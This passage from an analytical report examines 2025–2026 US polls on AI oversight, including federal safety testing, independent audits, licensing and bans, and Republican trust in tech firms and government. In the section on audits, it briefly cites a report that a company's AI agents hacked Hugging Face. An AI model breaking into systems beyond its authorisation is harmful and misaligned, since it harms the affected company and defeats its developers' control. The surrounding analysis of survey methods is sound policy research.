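Republicans have been at least as favorable to a more powerful body. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which informs people about a proposal before asking for their recommendation, surveyed 2,509 adults nationwide about a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs, advise on policy and "enforce regulation". Its report *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats were in favor. The 13-point difference from AIPI's Republican result doesn't show that Republicans prefer a regulator to a testing office, because the two surveys used different samples and presented the proposals differently.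 The Maryland interviews took place on February 11–26, when the Trump administration was still committed to deregulating AI, so Republicans' openness to federal oversight can't be just a response to Trump's plan in May.

### Children, families and the eleven harms

In its May survey with YouGov, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) asked two questions to learn which dangers voters thought the government should look for. Unlike the survey's main question, about the administration's proposal, these did not mention the White House. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security, and 87% wanted them evaluated for their effects on the well-being of children and families. Support for each was about equal among Trump and Harris voters.

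IFS then presented 11 categories of harm in random order, including harms to national security, mental health, privacy and the elderly. A majority of voters favored evaluating AI systems for each one, and IFS describes the support as bipartisan.

IFS argues from this that voters want much wider testing than officials propose. It says experts and policymakers concentrate on national security, cybersecurity and the financial system, while the public considers harms to ordinary people just as critical. IFS finds the result on families especially interesting because AI safety experts don't usually focus on evaluations concerning families. Voters would have heard little about them, so IFS calls their support "potentially the more organic".

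The argument is right about the officials. The benchmarks in the June order cover only cyber capabilities, and the order does not provide for testing a model's effects on children.

The claim about voters is harder to support, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to one more evaluation. With 88% supporting one kind and 87% the other, at least 75% must have supported both (88 + 87 − 100 = 75), and the survey can't show which they would keep if an office with CAISI's budget could do only one. It would have revealed more if it had asked people to choose the three most important harms from the list, or told them that each additional evaluation might delay a release. Unfamiliarity doesn't necessarily make an answer more organic, either. People often agree with reasonable-sounding ideas they've never thought about, and few will tell a pollster that children's well-being isn't worth checking.

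The University of Maryland survey provides better evidence that Republicans would accept government tests for more than national security. It described AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, pay a health insurance claim or hire an applicant. Under the proposal, new programs like these would first have to pass a government-designed test of whether they follow regulations, protect data and avoid unintended bias. Nationally, 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats supported the proposal. When the Program for Public Consultation repeated the question in 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts in May and June, Republican support ranged from 69% to 91%.

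This proposal is stricter than most in the AI security polls, since a program that failed could not be used. It also applies to different products. A hiring program may be far less capable than a frontier model and still treat applicants unfairly, so a voter could want tests for one and have no opinion about the other.

Wider testing would also require different methods. Experts can try to get a model to help with a cyberattack before anyone else has access to it, but a chatbot's effect on a child's well-being depends on the product a company builds around the model and on how the child uses it over months. The June framework offers at most thirty days of access before a limited release, which would reveal little about that effect.

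## Independent third-party audits

In the Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) survey, 85% of Republican respondents supported requiring AI companies to undergo outside audits, compared with 76% for the government testing plan attributed to Trump. But people use the word "audit" for very different arrangements, and companies have much more control over some than others.

### How independent an audit can be

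A company's own tests are often the best informed, because its staff know the model and have full access to it. But the staff work for a company that wants to release the model, and managers can overrule them. Duball cites a New York Times report that concerns raised by OpenAI staff about the cybersecurity of the company's models went unheeded months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

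In a government inspection, officials do the checking. A law can give them the power to demand access, although the federal testing office, CAISI, has so far relied on companies' consent. Officials can also use secret information. The June order's method for measuring models' cyber capabilities is classified, so a private auditor without security clearance couldn't apply it.

A company can also commission an outside assessment. It picks a specialist firm, agrees with the firm on what to examine, and usually decides who else can read the report. Such an assessment can find serious problems, but the company can keep awkward subjects out of it or hire a more accommodating firm next time.

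An independent audit takes at least some of those decisions away from the company. There is no agreed line between a commissioned assessment and an independent audit, and payment by the company doesn't by itself rule out independence. Publicly listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but a committee of the board chooses the firm, and US law created a separate body to inspect the auditors' work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors of AI. The question is a good one, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do this work.

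An auditor could examine the company's procedures, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and whether anyone could release a model without approval. The audit could also cover security, including whether a thief could steal the model, or the model itself and what it could help an attacker do.

Failing an audit could mean as little as a private letter to management or as much as a ban on release. A private letter works only if the managers or directors who read it want to act. A published report would also let customers, investors and officials respond.

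### ARI's question

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked respondents whether they would support requiring "advanced AI companies" to undergo independent third-party audits to "verify their systems ...". The table compares the answers with those on the government testing plan, using weighted counts from the same 750 people.

| Answer | Third-party audits | Government testing plan |
|---|---|---|
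| Strongly support | 375 (50%) | 350 (47%) |
| Somewhat support | 259 (35%) | 222 (30%) |
| Somewhat oppose | 39 (5%) | 56 (8%) |
| Strongly oppose | 17 (2%) | 36 (5%) |
| Not sure | 60 (8%) | 85 (11%) |

Audits had 62 more supporters than testing, a gap of about eight points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error would be only about six points after allowing for weighting, even if the two groups of supporters overlapped as little as possible.

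One plausible reason for the gap is that the audit question didn't mention the government as the examiner. A Republican who worries about both dangerous AI and federal power could be more comfortable supporting an outside audit than a federal test. The audit question also didn't mention Trump, which could have raised or lowered support. The word "independent" may have raised support too, because it sounds appealing.

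Question order may also have contributed. If Morning Consult asked the questions in the order shown in the topline, most respondents had just said that "Big Tech" companies should not be allowed to police themselves, and a third-party audit is the obvious alternative.

### What a yes leaves open

The question combines two tests that a system could pass or fail separately. A model kept in a data center where nobody can steal it is secure, but it still poses a national security risk if it can provide instructions for making a dangerous virus. A customer service chatbot that leaks people's addresses is insecure but doesn't pose that kind of risk. Survey researchers call a question like this *double-barreled* because a single answer has to cover two subjects. Respondents could have said yes because they cared only about leaked data or only about bioweapons.

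This probably didn't inflate the result by much, since most people who want one of these checks are unlikely to object to the other. But it makes the 85% harder to interpret. A lawmaker couldn't tell from it whether Republicans would be satisfied with a cybersecurity audit, which many existing firms could carry out, or would expect a test of whether the model can help with weapons.

The word "verify" also suggests more certainty than an audit can easily provide. An auditor can confirm that a company has fixed a known weakness, or that a model failed to help in a particular set of tests. Showing that the model poses no major risk is much harder, because a user may later find a way of asking that the auditor never tried. Respondents could reasonably have assumed that a system that passed an audit was safe.

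ARI was clear that audits would be compulsory, which makes this a firmer proposal than its testing plan. But it didn't say who would conduct the audits or who would choose the auditor, and it mentioned no cost, delay or penalty. It also gave no argument against audits, such as that they would burden smaller developers, expose trade secrets to outsiders or give the public false confidence.

Another ARI question suggests that some of the support for required audits was soft. When the choices were independent security testing required by law, voluntary testing by the companies and no testing standards at all, 534 respondents chose the legal requirement, compared with 634 who supported required audits. At least 100 supporters of required audits therefore did not choose required independent testing when they had alternatives. Testing and auditing aren't identical, though, so a person could consistently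 want one and not the other.

### Other polls on independent checking

Pollsters have rarely asked Republicans about audits of frontier AI companies. The AI Policy Institute compared Democrats and Republicans on 15 measures, such as export controls and whistleblower protections, but did not include outside audits. The University of Maryland's surveys asked about government audits of AI programs that make decisions about people. ARI's 85% therefore has no close match in these surveys. Three other polls asked related questions of adults in general.

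The closest polling on third-party audits comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technology and national security. Asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company behind each system (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

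These figures add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one answer. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government (72 + 48 − 100), evidently seeing no conflict between them. The 24-point lead for independent experts also affects how to read the polls on government testing. ARI and the AI Policy Institute asked whether people supported or opposed such testing without offering independent experts as an alternative, so some who said yes may simply have wanted someone other than the company to check.

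Vigers and Lall give no party breakdown for this question. The 28% of adults who didn't choose independent experts are as large a group as all the adults who call themselves Republicans in Pew's surveys, so the overall result doesn't reveal much about Republicans. Republicans might like independent experts more than other people do because the experts aren't part of the government, or they might distrust anyone described as an expert. The survey also predates Claude Mythos and the arguments of 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) presents a newer June survey of 3,152 adults, but its highlights are about AI use, trust and training for work.

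Unlike ARI's question, Quinnipiac's included a drawback. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Support for independent oversight can evidently persist when a question includes at least one objection. However, the question was about standards, not the audits that check whether companies meet them. A company could have to meet an independent standard and still be allowed to certify itself.

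The overall figure sets a rough minimum for Republican support. Since 28% of adults call themselves Republicans, support among them was probably at least about 50%, even in the far-fetched case that all of the 14% who didn't support the standards were Republicans. The true figure is likely to be much higher. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, almost the same as the 80% of all adults.

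The third poll, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people which three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organization each got 21%. Seventeen percent trusted none of those listed.

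Support for independent experts is weaker than their first place suggests, because people had three picks and just over half didn't choose them. Regulating also involves more than auditing, since a regulator writes rules and punishes companies that break them. Someone could want outside experts to inspect a model and report on it, but think that only elected officials should decide what happens next. Navigator's 48% and ARI's 85% are therefore compatible, even before accounting for the fact that the first figure covers all Americans and the second covers Republicans.

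### Would the September accord satisfy them?

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 contains a promise that sounds like ARI's proposal, so it allows a practical test of what the 85% figure means.

| | ARI's question | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Companies must undergo audits | Companies volunteer |
| Auditor | An independent third party | An "independent external auditor" that each company hires |
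| Subject | Security of systems and national security risks | Whether the company's internal controls work |
| Who evaluates the findings | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
| If the company fails | Not specified | No enforcement mechanism announced |

Supporters who mainly wanted an outsider to look at the companies' work might well accept this. The subject of the audits is also closer to ARI's than it first appears. According to Duball, the controls are supposed to monitor each model's "capabilities and alignment" (whether it behaves as its developers intend), so a thorough auditor would have to ask how the company looks for dangerous abilities. The auditor would still be checking the company's methods rather than testing the model itself.

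Trump gave one reason for limiting outsiders to auditing procedures when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". If he is right, an ordinary audit firm may not be able to do more than that at first. But CAISI's evaluations show that outsiders with the right skills and access can test the models directly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House described the auditors' job in terms that sound broader than checking controls.

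The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check the controls against.

The larger gap is that a voluntary accord provides an outside auditor without a legal requirement, whereas ARI asked about *requiring* audits. Its survey shows that the requirement mattered to many supporters. Of the 750 respondents, 634 supported audits and 534 wanted independent testing required by law, so at least 418 (634 + 534 − 750) held both views. That is at least 56% of the sample and about two-thirds of those who supported audits.

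Some might accept it anyway because Trump negotiated it, or because they see it as "a start", as Mark Zuckerberg called it. Others might be put off by how Trump described it. Rugaber and colleagues quote him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but most of ARI's respondents had said that companies developing powerful AI shouldn't police themselves. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", which could make the audits more credible if its members had access to the findings and were willing to criticize the companies.

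In Navigator's early October survey, conducted days after the accord was signed, 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation of AI. This suggests that the promise of voluntary audits had not persuaded most Republicans that the existing rules were enough. The survey is only indirect evidence of their views on the accord, because many of them may not have heard of it and the auditors hadn't started work.

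## Required by law or left to companies

The September accord lets each company back out of an audit, and the June order lets each developer refuse a federal test. Proposals for overseeing AI differ mainly in how much of that freedom they would remove, and the options polled form a rough five-step scale.

| Step | What a company may do | Poll options that match |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Release a model without testing it | ARI: no testing standards; AIPI: no regulation; Politico: government stays out |
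| Voluntary testing | Decide for itself whether to test a model or let officials test it | ARI: companies test voluntarily; AIPI: voluntary review, light-touch oversight |
| Required testing | Release a model only after a test, though a bad result might not stop it | ARI: independent testing required by law; AIPI: required review |
| Government approval | Release a model only if officials agree | ARI: government approval |
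| Temporary ban | Keep existing models but not build more powerful ones | AIPI: ban |

A few options don't fit on a single step. The "regulatory guardrails" in the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) survey would require companies to build protections into their models, for instance against helping to create bioweapons. That is more than testing, but the option doesn't mention official approval. AIPI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also each asked about a review like the one for new drugs, which could mean required testing or approval.

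The June order falls under the voluntary option, only one step up from no rules on the scale above. Most Republicans in both surveys wanted something stricter, although the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, calls the order "a middle ground".

### Few want no rules at all

In the Politico poll published in May, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies to work out. Politico's article combines those two answers into a single figure, although strict regulations could include required testing or official approval, while broad principles might compel very little. AIPI found that 59% of Trump voters preferred required review to voluntary review, so many of Politico's three in four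 probably want firm obligations, but that is a guess based on a different survey.

Other polls also put opposition to any rules at around one in ten. In ARI's survey, 12% of Republicans wanted no testing standards, and in AIPI's, 9% of Republicans preferred no regulation to guardrails. Fox News found in December 2025 that about one in ten voters of all parties didn't think AI should be regulated at all. Another 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, while 61% chose Congress, the president or state governments.

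People who reject a complete absence of rules don't always want new ones, though. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, without naming a policy. Only 7% of Republicans said too much, and 53% said too little. But 39% said about right, when the administration was still committed to deregulation. Some of them may not have known what the government was doing. Others were presumably content with a hands-off approach, and a poll that offers only "regulation" and "no regulation" would not identify them.

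Republicans who want AI rules disagree about whether the federal government or the states should set them. In Politico's poll, 59% of Trump voters preferred the federal government and 24% preferred the states. Most Republicans in AIPI's survey would let states regulate AI, with 47% allowing it until Congress passes a law and another 20% allowing it with no such limit. Only 20% would bar states from regulating AI.

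### Voluntary or required testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the 750 Republicans it polled to choose among three approaches to oversight. Most of them, 71% (534 people), chose independent security testing required by law for the most advanced systems. Another 17% (129) said companies should voluntarily test their own systems, and 12% (87) wanted systems released without any mandatory or voluntary testing standards.

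The poll offered a choice between a legal requirement for independent testing and a voluntary approach in which companies would test themselves. Respondents could not choose to have outside experts test models by agreement, as the federal testing office CAISI does, or to have a law make companies run their own tests. Some of the 71% may therefore have cared more about who does the testing than about whether companies can refuse. The legal requirement also covered only "the most advanced AI systems", which probably made it easier to accept for people who dislike regulating ordinary software.

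AIPI's question better isolated support for compulsion. The federal government would do the testing under both options, which differed only in whether companies had to submit their models. Republicans preferred required review by 62% to 24%, with 14% not sure. This is the best evidence in either survey that most Republicans favor compulsion itself. However, the question mentioned no drawback to required review, such as delay or expense, even though AIPI says its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection.

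The two results are closer than they look, because ARI's question had no "not sure" option. Among Republicans in AIPI's poll who made a choice, 72% favored required review (62 ÷ 86), compared with 71% in ARI's. The questions were worded differently, so such a close match is partly luck, but the two separate samples gave similar results.

AIPI posed five other choices relevant to the scale. The table shows the Republican results, which have a margin of error of about seven points after weighting.

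| Option most Republicans chose | Share | Alternative | Share | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required review | 62% | Voluntary review | 24% | 14% |
| Focus on safety review | 62% | Focus on AI opportunity | 23% | 15% |
| Drug-style safety review | 64% | Light-touch oversight | 24% | 13% |
| Guardrails | 77% | No regulation | 9% | 14% |
| Guardrails | 69% | Temporary ban | 18% | 14% |
| Temporary ban | 56% | No regulation | 24% | 19% |

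AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between safety and opportunity. It told them that some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials worried about releasing dangerous models without review. The opportunity option was for the government to avoid new review requirements, and the safety option was for it to "more actively review" advanced models before release. The 62% who chose safety weren't necessarily asking for a legal requirement, since officials could review models by agreement with companies.

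The question about drug-style review began with a warning about red tape. 
In response, 64% chose a formal review before wide release over having the government rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after problems occurred.

About a quarter of Republicans chose the less strict option in all three of these questions, even though that option ranged from voluntary federal testing to no new review requirements. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for more or less government involvement rather than a view about a particular arrangement. The majority for the stricter option therefore looks solid, but the exact percentages are a poor guide to which version of review Republicans would choose if Congress were drafting one.

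Among voters of all parties aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of voters overall.

AIPI's question about required review didn't mention Trump, who has since moved further away from legal requirements. In September he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the 62% might change their answer if a pollster told them that.

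### Drug-style review or government approval

ARI also asked how the federal government should approach "risky AI systems". Half of the respondents (372 people) said it should require a safety review "like how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates new medications for risks". Another 41% (309) said the government must approve systems as safe and secure before release, and 9% (69) said neither.

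For several reasons, the question doesn't show that the 91% of Republicans who chose either of the first two answers want *licensing*, meaning that a company would need the government's permission to release a model.

Only the approval option clearly describes licensing. The drug-style review option mentions only evaluating risks, so people may have understood it differently. Some who chose it may have assumed that a model could fail the review and stay off the market, as a medicine can. Others may have pictured experts writing a report, with the company free to release the model afterward. Support for licensing could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 91% on this question alone.

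It is also hard to say which option Republicans prefer because the two are similar. The drug-style review led by about eight points, only slightly more than chance could explain, and it had the advantage of being compared to a familiar agency.

The bigger problem is that the question offered no voluntary option. A Republican who thought companies should test their own systems could pick one of two forms of compulsory federal oversight or "neither", which might feel like saying that risky systems need no attention. There was no "not sure" option either.

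In ARI's figures, 216 respondents (129 + 87) chose voluntary testing or no standards on the three-way question about testing, but only 69 chose "neither" on this one. So at least 147 people, about 20% of the sample, rejected legally required testing on the three-way question but endorsed compulsory review or government approval on this one. They make up more than a fifth of the 91% who endorsed either option.

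The number of respondents who chose a legal requirement both times is a better measure of firm support. It is at most 534, the number who wanted testing required by law, and at least 465 (534 + 681 − 750). That is between 62% and 71% of the sample, in line with AIPI's results. Even this measures support for compulsory federal oversight of some kind, not for licensing specifically. To measure support for licensing, a pollster would have to offer voluntary testing, required testing and government approval side by side, which neither ARI nor AIPI did.

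### When Republicans choose a ban

AIPI's ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Companies could build them only after more research had proved they would be safe. This is much stricter than requiring approval before release, because it would also stop development.

In the AI Policy Institute (2026) crosstabs, Republicans preferred the ban to no regulation by 56% to 24%, and Trump voters split the same way. But when the choice was between the ban and guardrails, Republicans preferred guardrails by 69% to 18%.

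The same people answered both questions, so at least 38% of Republicans (56 − 18) chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. This result backs the AI Policy Institute's conclusion that support for the ban looks more like opposition to leaving AI unregulated than a call for prohibition. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, reached a similar view from Politico's poll, telling the outlet that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down".

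Given a choice between local data centers with no AI-specific rules and no new data centers, 49% of Republicans preferred no new data centers. That share fell to 29% when the data centers' AI systems would have to meet safety and security standards.

Republican support for no regulation also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a ban, 24% chose no regulation, but only 9% did when it was guardrails. So at least 15% preferred no rules to a ban but did not choose no rules over moderate guardrails.

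Guardrails beat each of the two alternatives one-on-one, which makes them a *Condorcet winner*. This is stronger evidence of support than a high approval figure, because respondents had to reject an alternative each time. But the poll offered only three options, and its wording favored guardrails. The guardrails option was described as stopping AI from being used for bioweapons and from evading human control. The description of the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users and mentioned no benefit, such as faster innovation. The 77% support for guardrails over no regulation is probably near the highest that mandatory rules would get in any poll question.

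In another AIPI item, 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them. This is close to a ban, though the item did not use the word. Its threshold of smarter-than-human AI is higher than the ban's threshold of anything more powerful than today's models, so a person could agree with the item and still oppose the ban. The item also offered no competing approach, so respondents could agree without rejecting an alternative. Both sides of a debate over a halt could cite Republican opinion, with supporters pointing to the 83% and opponents to the 18%.

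The parties differed more on the ban than on most of AIPI's proposals. Democrats preferred it to no regulation by 73% to 11%, and their support was 17 points higher than Republicans', which is more than chance would explain. AIPI's report calls the 11-point gap on export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but its own toplines show wider gaps on the ban and, at 12 points each, on drug-style review and on safety versus opportunity.

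### AIPI's 65% chart

A chart in AIPI's report is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%". It shows eight results, from 66% for formal safety review to 77% for guardrails over no regulation. One of the eight, keeping AI away from America's enemies, is a goal rather than an oversight measure.

The heading is wrong about the survey as a whole. Support was below 65% for required review (62%), a focus on safety review (62%), drug-style review (64%) and government-led safety standards (61%). Support for government safety testing was exactly 65%, not above it. Only 49% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. The text above the chart makes a narrower claim, that every measure "in this set" has majority support, which is true of the eight it shows.

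The difference between 62% and 66% is statistically trivial in a sample of 339 Republicans. The questions left out of the chart matter more, because three of them asked Republicans to choose between stronger government review and a lighter approach. Those three come closest to the decision facing Congress.

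## Trust in large technology companies and in government

Republicans who want required review of AI support something their party usually argues against. A survey conducted on November 24–25, 2025 for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, shows the contrast because it asked the same 2,257 likely voters about regulating AI and about regulating business in general. The survey took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and before Trump floated any testing plan that Republicans could rally around.

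The table gives results from Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025).

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI companies to prioritize safety adequately | 58% | 78% |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 74% | 81% |
| More worried the government will regulate AI too little | 62% | 71% |
| More worried the government will regulate AI too much | 24% | 20% |
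| More worried the government will regulate business too little | 25% | 65% |
| More worried the government will regulate business too much | 61% | 27% |
| Developers should have to meet national safety standards before release | 82% | 87% |

Republicans' views on regulating AI were almost exactly the reverse of their views on regulating business, while Democrats gave similar answers on both. The parties were 40 points apart on whether business gets too little regulation, but only nine points apart on AI.

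Among Republicans, 62% worried about too little regulation of AI, while 25% worried about too little regulation of business and 61% about too much. At least 37% (62 − 25) therefore worried about too little regulation of AI but not of business, and at least 23% (62 + 61 − 100) worried about too little regulation of AI and too much of business.

The two questions probably brought different companies to mind. "Business" includes local restaurants that deal with paperwork, while few people know anyone who runs an AI laboratory. Question order may also have contributed to the difference. If respondents saw the questions in the listed order, they had just been asked about trusting AI companies and about the influence of large technology companies. Respondents said only which worry was greater, so the results don't distinguish a Republican who wanted one modest rule from one who wanted licensing.

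Distrust of the companies can't fully explain the switch. Only 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to prioritize safety and another 24% were not sure, which leaves 58% who distrusted them. But 82% wanted required standards, so at least 24% (82 − 58) wanted standards without saying that they distrusted the companies. These views are compatible, just as people can like a restaurant and still want it inspected.

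### What "Big Tech" adds

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Republicans whether they agreed that "Big Tech companies developing powerful AI systems should not be allowed to police themselves". Eighty-two percent agreed (52% strongly and 30% somewhat), 11% disagreed and 7% were not sure.

The question's wording may well have raised this figure. "Big Tech" is a term used mostly by critics, and letting someone "police themselves" sounds like a mistake even before the rules are explained. The question also asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, and agreeing meant favoring outside control. Survey researchers have long found that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which is called *acquiescence bias*.

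The label is also vague. *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, lists OpenAI alongside Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. Someone answering ARI's question might have been thinking of OpenAI's models or of how Facebook treats political posts.

The label "Big Tech" may even make Republicans more willing to support policies they usually dislike. Tech Oversight Project's *Three-quarters of Americans see through tech CEOs’ MAGA posturing* (2025) reports that 60% of Republicans in a June 2025 survey of 541 voters supported taxing Big Tech to offset costs associated with the industry. This result is only suggestive because the release doesn't compare it with support for a similar tax on other large companies.

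The Demand Progress survey asked people to choose between required national safety standards and letting developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough. Republicans chose the standards by 82% to 9%. ARI also found 82%, but its question used the loaded label "Big Tech" and an agree/disagree format. The Demand Progress question referred to "developers of advanced AI systems" and didn't use that format. The exact match is partly coincidence, but the result makes it hard to argue that ARI's majority depends on the label or the format.

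Agreement with ARI's statement doesn't show what respondents would put in place of self-policing. In weighted counts, 613 respondents agreed with it, but only 534 chose independent testing required by law when ARI offered three approaches to oversight. At least 79 people, about 11% of the sample, therefore rejected self-policing but chose either voluntary testing by the companies or no standards. Some of them may have been inconsistent. Others may have wanted pressure from customers, investors or the courts, which ARI's options didn't include.

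### When the alternative is government

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked respondents to choose between company-led and government-led AI safety standards. It presented the argument that AI companies "understand the technology best" and should lead in developing the standards, then the argument that government should have a stronger role because the risks could affect the public and national security. Either the companies or federal officials would write the standards and judge whether companies were meeting them.

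Republicans preferred government-led standards by 61% to 25%, with 14% not sure. Democrats preferred them by 67% to 23%. The difference between the parties is small enough to be due to chance.

The company-led option in AIPI's question amounts to self-policing, but it drew more Republican support than self-policing did in other polls. Only 11% of Republicans disagreed with ARI's statement, and only 9% in the Demand Progress survey would let developers decide for themselves. AIPI's question differed in at least two ways, and it's impossible to tell which mattered more: it included the companies' best argument, and it offered the federal government as the only alternative. Still, about six in ten Republicans chose the government after reading the case against it, and that share is a better guide to their support for federal oversight than the 82%.

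Voters who distrust both the government and the companies can still choose the government as the less bad option. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports on the firm's June survey, which asked whether respondents trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models. Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%, so more than half picked neither. The administration and Anthropic were in a public dispute at the time, which probably pushed some Republicans toward the government.

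Republicans polled by Verasight, like the wider public, were much more willing to let the government block an AI system found to pose a risk (80%) than to give the government the final say in safety disputes (52%).

A YouGov survey of 1,275 adults in July found distrust of both large technology companies and government. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage AI. Nearly half trusted none of the institutions on a list that included small businesses, Congress, state and local officials and the Trump administration. The survey's sponsor, the Little Tech Association, represents smaller technology companies that want limits on their largest competitors. The published results don't include separate figures for Republicans.

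In June, Fox News asked voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. They chose Big Tech by 52% to 47%, whereas in 2019 they had chosen government by 58% to 35%. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes Republicans as split, while very conservative voters chose big government by 11 points. An even split is striking for a party long associated with suspicion of Washington. But the question forced a choice, so many on each side may have been nearly as worried about the other threat.

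People who distrust both large technology companies and government have reason to favor independent auditors. In Verasight's survey, 87% of Republicans supported requiring independent third parties to review the most powerful models, close to the 85% who supported outside audits in ARI's survey.

### Whom voters would put in charge

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 61% of voters most trusted some part of government to regulate AI, with 26% naming state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Fox News, 2025). The tech industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, but this conflicts less with the findings above than it seems to, because the poll split government into three answers. The poll also left out federal agencies and independent experts, which might have drawn support from every other answer.

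Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that men and voters aged 65 or over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the industry. The article doesn't give percentages for Republicans, but Republicans and Republican leaners made up 41% of the sample. Even if the 11% of voters who chose the president all belonged to that group, at most about 27% of it (11 ÷ 41) trusted him most. Most Republicans evidently didn't want AI regulation to rest mainly with the White House, although they may have trusted it to play some part.

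Fox used a different format in May 2026, letting voters assign responsibility to more than one body. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 54% of voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. Voters across demographic groups broadly wanted both industry and government to be responsible.

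The question behind the 54% did not separate the duty to build a safe product from the authority to decide whether it is safe, so the result does not establish support for self-regulation. A carmaker, for example, has a great deal of responsibility for its brakes, but most people would still want someone else to set the standard and check them.

*Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that 74% of voters in an autumn poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Harris Poll and HarrisX conducted the poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. That figure covers voters of all parties. The closest result for Republicans alone comes from the University of Maryland's February survey, in which 79% favored a federal AI agency. The word "bipartisan" favored the Harvard proposal because it reassures people that the other party won't control the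 agency. A bipartisan agency would also be quite unlike CAISI, which answers to whichever administration is in office.

### Trust in the administration

Republicans in these surveys were judging a federal government led by Trump. In December 2025, Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters how much they trusted his administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. In the survey, which the Tech Oversight Project commissioned, 15% said a great deal, 21% a fair amount, 16% not a lot and 39% not at all, while 9% were not sure.

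Earlier questions may have lowered these figures. If respondents saw the questions in the order the topline lists them, they had just read that Trump had hosted technology executives at a White House dinner and signed an order to restrict state AI laws. They had also been asked whether the administration was too close to Big Tech.

The overall result is weak evidence about Republicans' views. In weighted counts, 984 people had little or no trust in the administration, but the sample included 1,112 Democrats and independents. They could account for all of the distrust, even if every Republican trusted the administration.

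The question about closeness to Big Tech is more informative. Only 476 respondents chose the statement that the administration was not too close to Big Tech and made decisions based on what was best for the country, so at least 212 of the 688 Republicans (31%) didn't choose it. Some of them were presumably unsure, and others may have disagreed with only one of the statement's two claims.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, 2026, provides better evidence. Among Republicans, 77% approved of the way Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. The gap therefore comes mainly from Republicans who had no view of his AI policy, which is unsurprising because that policy had kept changing over the previous year.

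Party loyalty can hide this uncertainty, because a Republican can prefer their party to the Democrats on AI without being confident that it knows what to do. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans named their own and 13% named the Democrats. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few adults in an AP-NORC poll published in October thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

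Republicans might support federal oversight less under a Democratic president. In Verasight's survey, conducted while Trump was in office, 53 percent of Democrats would give the government the final say in safety disputes, almost the same as the Republican figure. Some Republicans would probably also support the government's authority under a president they dislike. This is a guess, which a pollster could test by asking Republicans about the same powers under the next Democratic administration.

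### Objections to government oversight

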